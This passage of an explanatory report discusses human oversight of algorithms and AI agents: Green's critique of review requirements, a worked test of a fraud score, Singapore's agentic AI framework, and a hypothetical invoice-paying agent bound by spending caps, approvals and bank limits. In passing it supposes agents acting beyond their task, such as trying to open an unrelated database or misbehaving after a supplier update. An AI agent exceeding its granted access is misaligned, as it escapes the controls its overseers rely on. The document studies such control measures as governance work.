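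Work developing the account relies more on argument than on such trials. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed their four properties through structured discussion among researchers from several fields and illustrated them with invented scenarios. Methnani and colleagues left a quantitative analysis of variable autonomy to future work. Calvert derived the nine principles from existing literature after consulting six experts about which related concepts to include. The proposals are plausible, but this work does not establish that a company following them will have fewer accidents or that its managers will take their responsibility more seriously.

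Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable AI* that "meaningful human control" still has no universally accepted definition. A town that requires only "meaningful human control" in its contract with the shuttle company could therefore get anything from a supervisor with a stop button to a manager who has studied the test results. The town would do better to list the situations the shuttle must respond to and name the person who has to understand its limits.

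## Limits, tests and named managers in place of case-by-case review

If a town writes a shuttle's limits into a contract and names the person who must understand them, it moves some control from the remote supervisor to the organisations behind the service. Similar proposals exist for public agencies, companies that use AI agents, and banks. They require organisations to do more before a system makes its first decision, and they make senior people answer for the result.

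### Green's case against oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills and official guidance. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that these policies assume people can tell an algorithm's good outputs from its bad ones, although most of the evidence suggests they can't.

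Some of his evidence comes from experiments on reviewers, and some from police and courts. Police in London thought a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which raised detention rates. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score.

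Green doubts that requiring "meaningful" review would help much. The judges already had the authority to disagree. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. It is also odd for an agency to adopt an algorithm that predicts better than its staff and then ask the same staff to check the predictions.

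If review doesn't work, a rule that allows a system only if someone reviews it creates a false sense of security. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let sentencing judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested. Because of doubts about such programs' accuracy and fairness, the court required a list of known concerns to accompany the scores and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that never changes a sentence is useless, while one that does raises the concerns that discretion was supposed to remove.

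Oversight policies also shift blame to operators. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation". Yet the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green considers the chief and the companies more responsible than the investigators because they decided to put the system into use.

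The evidence on reviewers' abilities is stronger than the evidence on the policies' effects, though it has exceptions. Green cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His claim that oversight rules make flawed systems acceptable rests on cases like Loomis and Detroit, where officials used human involvement as a defence but might have kept the systems anyway.

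### What an agency would have to prove

Green's remedy, which he calls institutional oversight, first requires an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm should be used in the decision at all. He would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition, because greater accuracy would not make them just. For other uses, whether an algorithm is appropriate depends on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests for the task and is open to inspection, and the standard is stricter when an error could do more harm.

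| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit |

A program that calculates a pension from a fixed formula might belong at the bottom left. Deciding whether a claimant lied or made an honest mistake takes judgment, so a fraud score could at most help the caseworker decide.

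If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must test them together. Green suggests starting with members of the public, who are easier to recruit, and then testing the practitioners who would use the system. The agency may go ahead only if the results suggest that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that people can do the oversight expected of them. This goes beyond the AI Act, which requires no proof that operators resist automation bias.

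The benefits office could run such a test on 1,000 old claims for which investigators have established the right answer. Suppose it gets these results:

| Who decides | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers without the score | 90 |
| The score alone | 50 |
| Caseworkers who see the score | 58 |

The score improves the caseworkers' decisions, so the system meets half of Green's standard. But the caseworkers corrected 20 of the score's errors and added 28 of their own, so the office cannot claim that their review protects people from the score's mistakes. The office should also count wrongful accusations separately from missed fraud, and compare groups of claimants, because a low average error rate can hide a high one among, say, people with two surnames.

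A difference of eight errors could be due to chance. The office would need about 6,000 claims to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size, so small trials will often be inconclusive. Green presumes that oversight is ineffective until the agency shows otherwise, so an inconclusive result should stop adoption just as a bad one should. The office could then change the procedure, for example by having caseworkers record their own view before they see the score, and test again.

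Green sets no numerical threshold, so the agency would have to propose one and defend it in public. He wants the public or an elected body to approve the agency's report before the system is used. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments report on a technology's uses and effects, and the city council discusses the reports at an open meeting and decides whether to approve the plan. Green would also require the agency to keep monitoring the system after adoption, since the way people use an algorithm can change over time.

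### Singapore's framework for AI agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) considers it impractical for people to oversee everything that large numbers of AI agents do. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, first issued on 22 January 2026, instead combines limits set in advance with human approval at selected points. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

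IMDA advises organisations to give an agent only the tools and data it needs, make it follow a set procedure where one exists, and have a way to take it offline. Employees should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. People should approve actions that have high stakes, are irreversible or look unusual, such as an attempt to open a database unrelated to the task. Requests for approval should be short and clear.

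Before launch, the organisation should test whether the agent asks for approval when it is supposed to. After launch, it should log the agent's actions and set alerts, and a serious alert may halt the agent until someone investigates. IMDA accepts that some risk will remain and leaves each organisation to decide whether that risk is tolerable.

In its May 2026 version, IMDA added that organisations should generally prefer technical barriers to written instructions. Blocking an agent's access to a tool is more reliable than telling it not to use the tool. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it by default. IMDA also suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions, and how quickly they respond, to detect careless approval. But frequent overrides do not prove that the review is good, as Green's example of the judges shows.

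One of IMDA's case studies describes how the software company Dayos sorts its internal IT requests by how severe an error could be, whether staff could undo it and whether human review is realistic. An agent handles 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes. The case study shows that a company can work this way and reports savings on software licences, but it gives no error rates, so it doesn't establish how safe the results are.

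### An agent that pays invoices

IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. Suppose the benefits office uses an agent to pay its own suppliers. The agent can read invoices, orders and delivery records, and can pay only into bank accounts already on file. It may pay an invoice without approval if the invoice matches an order and a delivery, the supplier's bills for the week total no more than €2,000, and the amount is no more than twice that supplier's usual bill. The bank blocks any payment that would take the agent's total for the day above €20,000.

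| Invoice | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| €340 for paper, matching the order and delivery | The agent pays | It is within every limit |
| €9,500 for computers, matching the order and delivery | A finance officer decides | It is above €2,000 |
| Two bills of €1,500 from one supplier on the same day | A finance officer decides on the second | Together they exceed €2,000 |
| €1,300 for cleaning that usually costs €500 | A finance officer decides | The amount is unusual |
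| €450 for a repair, with a new bank account number | The agent cannot pay, and an officer phones the supplier | Only staff can change bank details |
| €3,000 for furniture while every officer is away | The payment waits | Nobody can approve it |

If 820 of 1,000 invoices a month are within the limits, a person reviews the other 180. At four minutes each, this takes 12 hours, compared with about 67 hours for all 1,000. The officer also sees a much higher proportion of doubtful invoices than before, which should make it easier to stay alert. If the agent goes wrong in an unexpected way, it can pay out at most €20,000 before the next day, whether or not anyone notices.

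The Hong Kong company Terminal 3 uses a similar ceiling for a payroll agent, according to IMDA. Before each monthly run, the human resources director specifies which employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those limits.

### Named managers in banks

Financial regulators have also begun to question case-by-case review. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important.

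Members of the Bank of England's AI consortium have raised similar doubts. They come from banks, technology companies and universities, and their views are not the Bank's. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members saying in February that keeping a human in the loop may become harder as firms move agents from back offices into markets. One member thought errors might become so hard to detect that firms would need to monitor a system's individual components in real time, as well as its outputs. For some high-risk uses, members suggested circuit breakers, which stop a system when it crosses a preset limit.

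The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime already makes named managers accountable for particular parts of a financial firm's business. In 2024, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out how the regime applies to AI, Regulation Tomorrow reports. Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance senior managers need about AI systems that could cause harm, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The committee also concluded that regulators were not doing enough about AI. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) rejected the committee's description of the Bank of England's approach as "wait and see".

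If a bank used the invoice agent, the named manager might be its head of operations. She would have to be able to explain why the threshold was €2,000, what the tests had shown and who responded to alerts. She would also need the power to suspend the agent, but she would not approve invoices herself. After a loss, the regulator could ask whether she had taken reasonable precautions, rather than only why a finance officer had missed one invoice. The guidance the committee wants would help her judge how much testing is enough.

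This kind of accountability works mainly through the manager's incentives. It cannot stop a wrong payment as the agent makes it, so the bank still needs the limits and, for some payments, the finance officer.

### Unforeseen cases, hearings and blame

Limits set in advance cover only the problems somebody anticipated. Suppose a cleaning firm bills the office €500 a month for visits that never take place, and an employee who is in on the fraud confirms them. The invoices match the records, so the agent pays. If an auditor checks 40 of the 820 automatic payments at random each month, the chance that a year's samples include at least one of the false invoices is about 45 percent, and the auditor would still have to recognise it. A finance officer who approved every invoice might miss the fraud too. The limits do keep the loss small, but this works because the office can count money, and it cannot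 set a similar limit on the harm from a false accusation of fraud.

A limit can also cause harm when it takes effect. Some members of the Bank of England's consortium worried that a kill switch might shut down a faulty system but also impede payments across the financial system. Whoever sets such a limit has to plan what will keep running after it takes effect.

A claimant may want to be heard by a person even if the office has excellent test results. Green agrees that justice in an individual case can require human judgment, and he would keep algorithms out of some decisions for that reason. He sees less value in a right to human review after an automated decision, because many people don't know about it or lack the means to use it, and the harm may already have happened. Before stopping any payment, the office could instead offer the claimant a conversation with an official who has the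 power to continue it. The office should judge these conversations by whether claimants can explain their circumstances and get an answer, as well as by how many errors the official corrects.

Organisations also have reasons to test leniently. An agency that has already paid for a system could choose easy cases, give its staff more time than they will have in practice, or decide what counts as success after seeing the results. Public approval helps only if councillors can spot such choices. It would be safer if the agency published its pass mark beforehand and an outside body selected the cases. Companies that follow Singapore's framework face no public vote and judge for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

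Finally, a named manager can become a moral crumple zone, like an operator. She usually has more control than a caseworker, since she can delay a launch or pay for more staff, so holding her responsible is often fairer. But the Bank of England's consortium discussed how little control firms may have over changes that outside suppliers make to their AI systems, often at short notice. If a supplier altered the model behind the invoice agent overnight and the agent began to misread amounts, the manager might be unable to prevent the first wrong payments. She could fairly answer for signing a contract that allowed unannounced changes, or for leaving the agent running after the first alert, but the supplier should answer for the faulty update.
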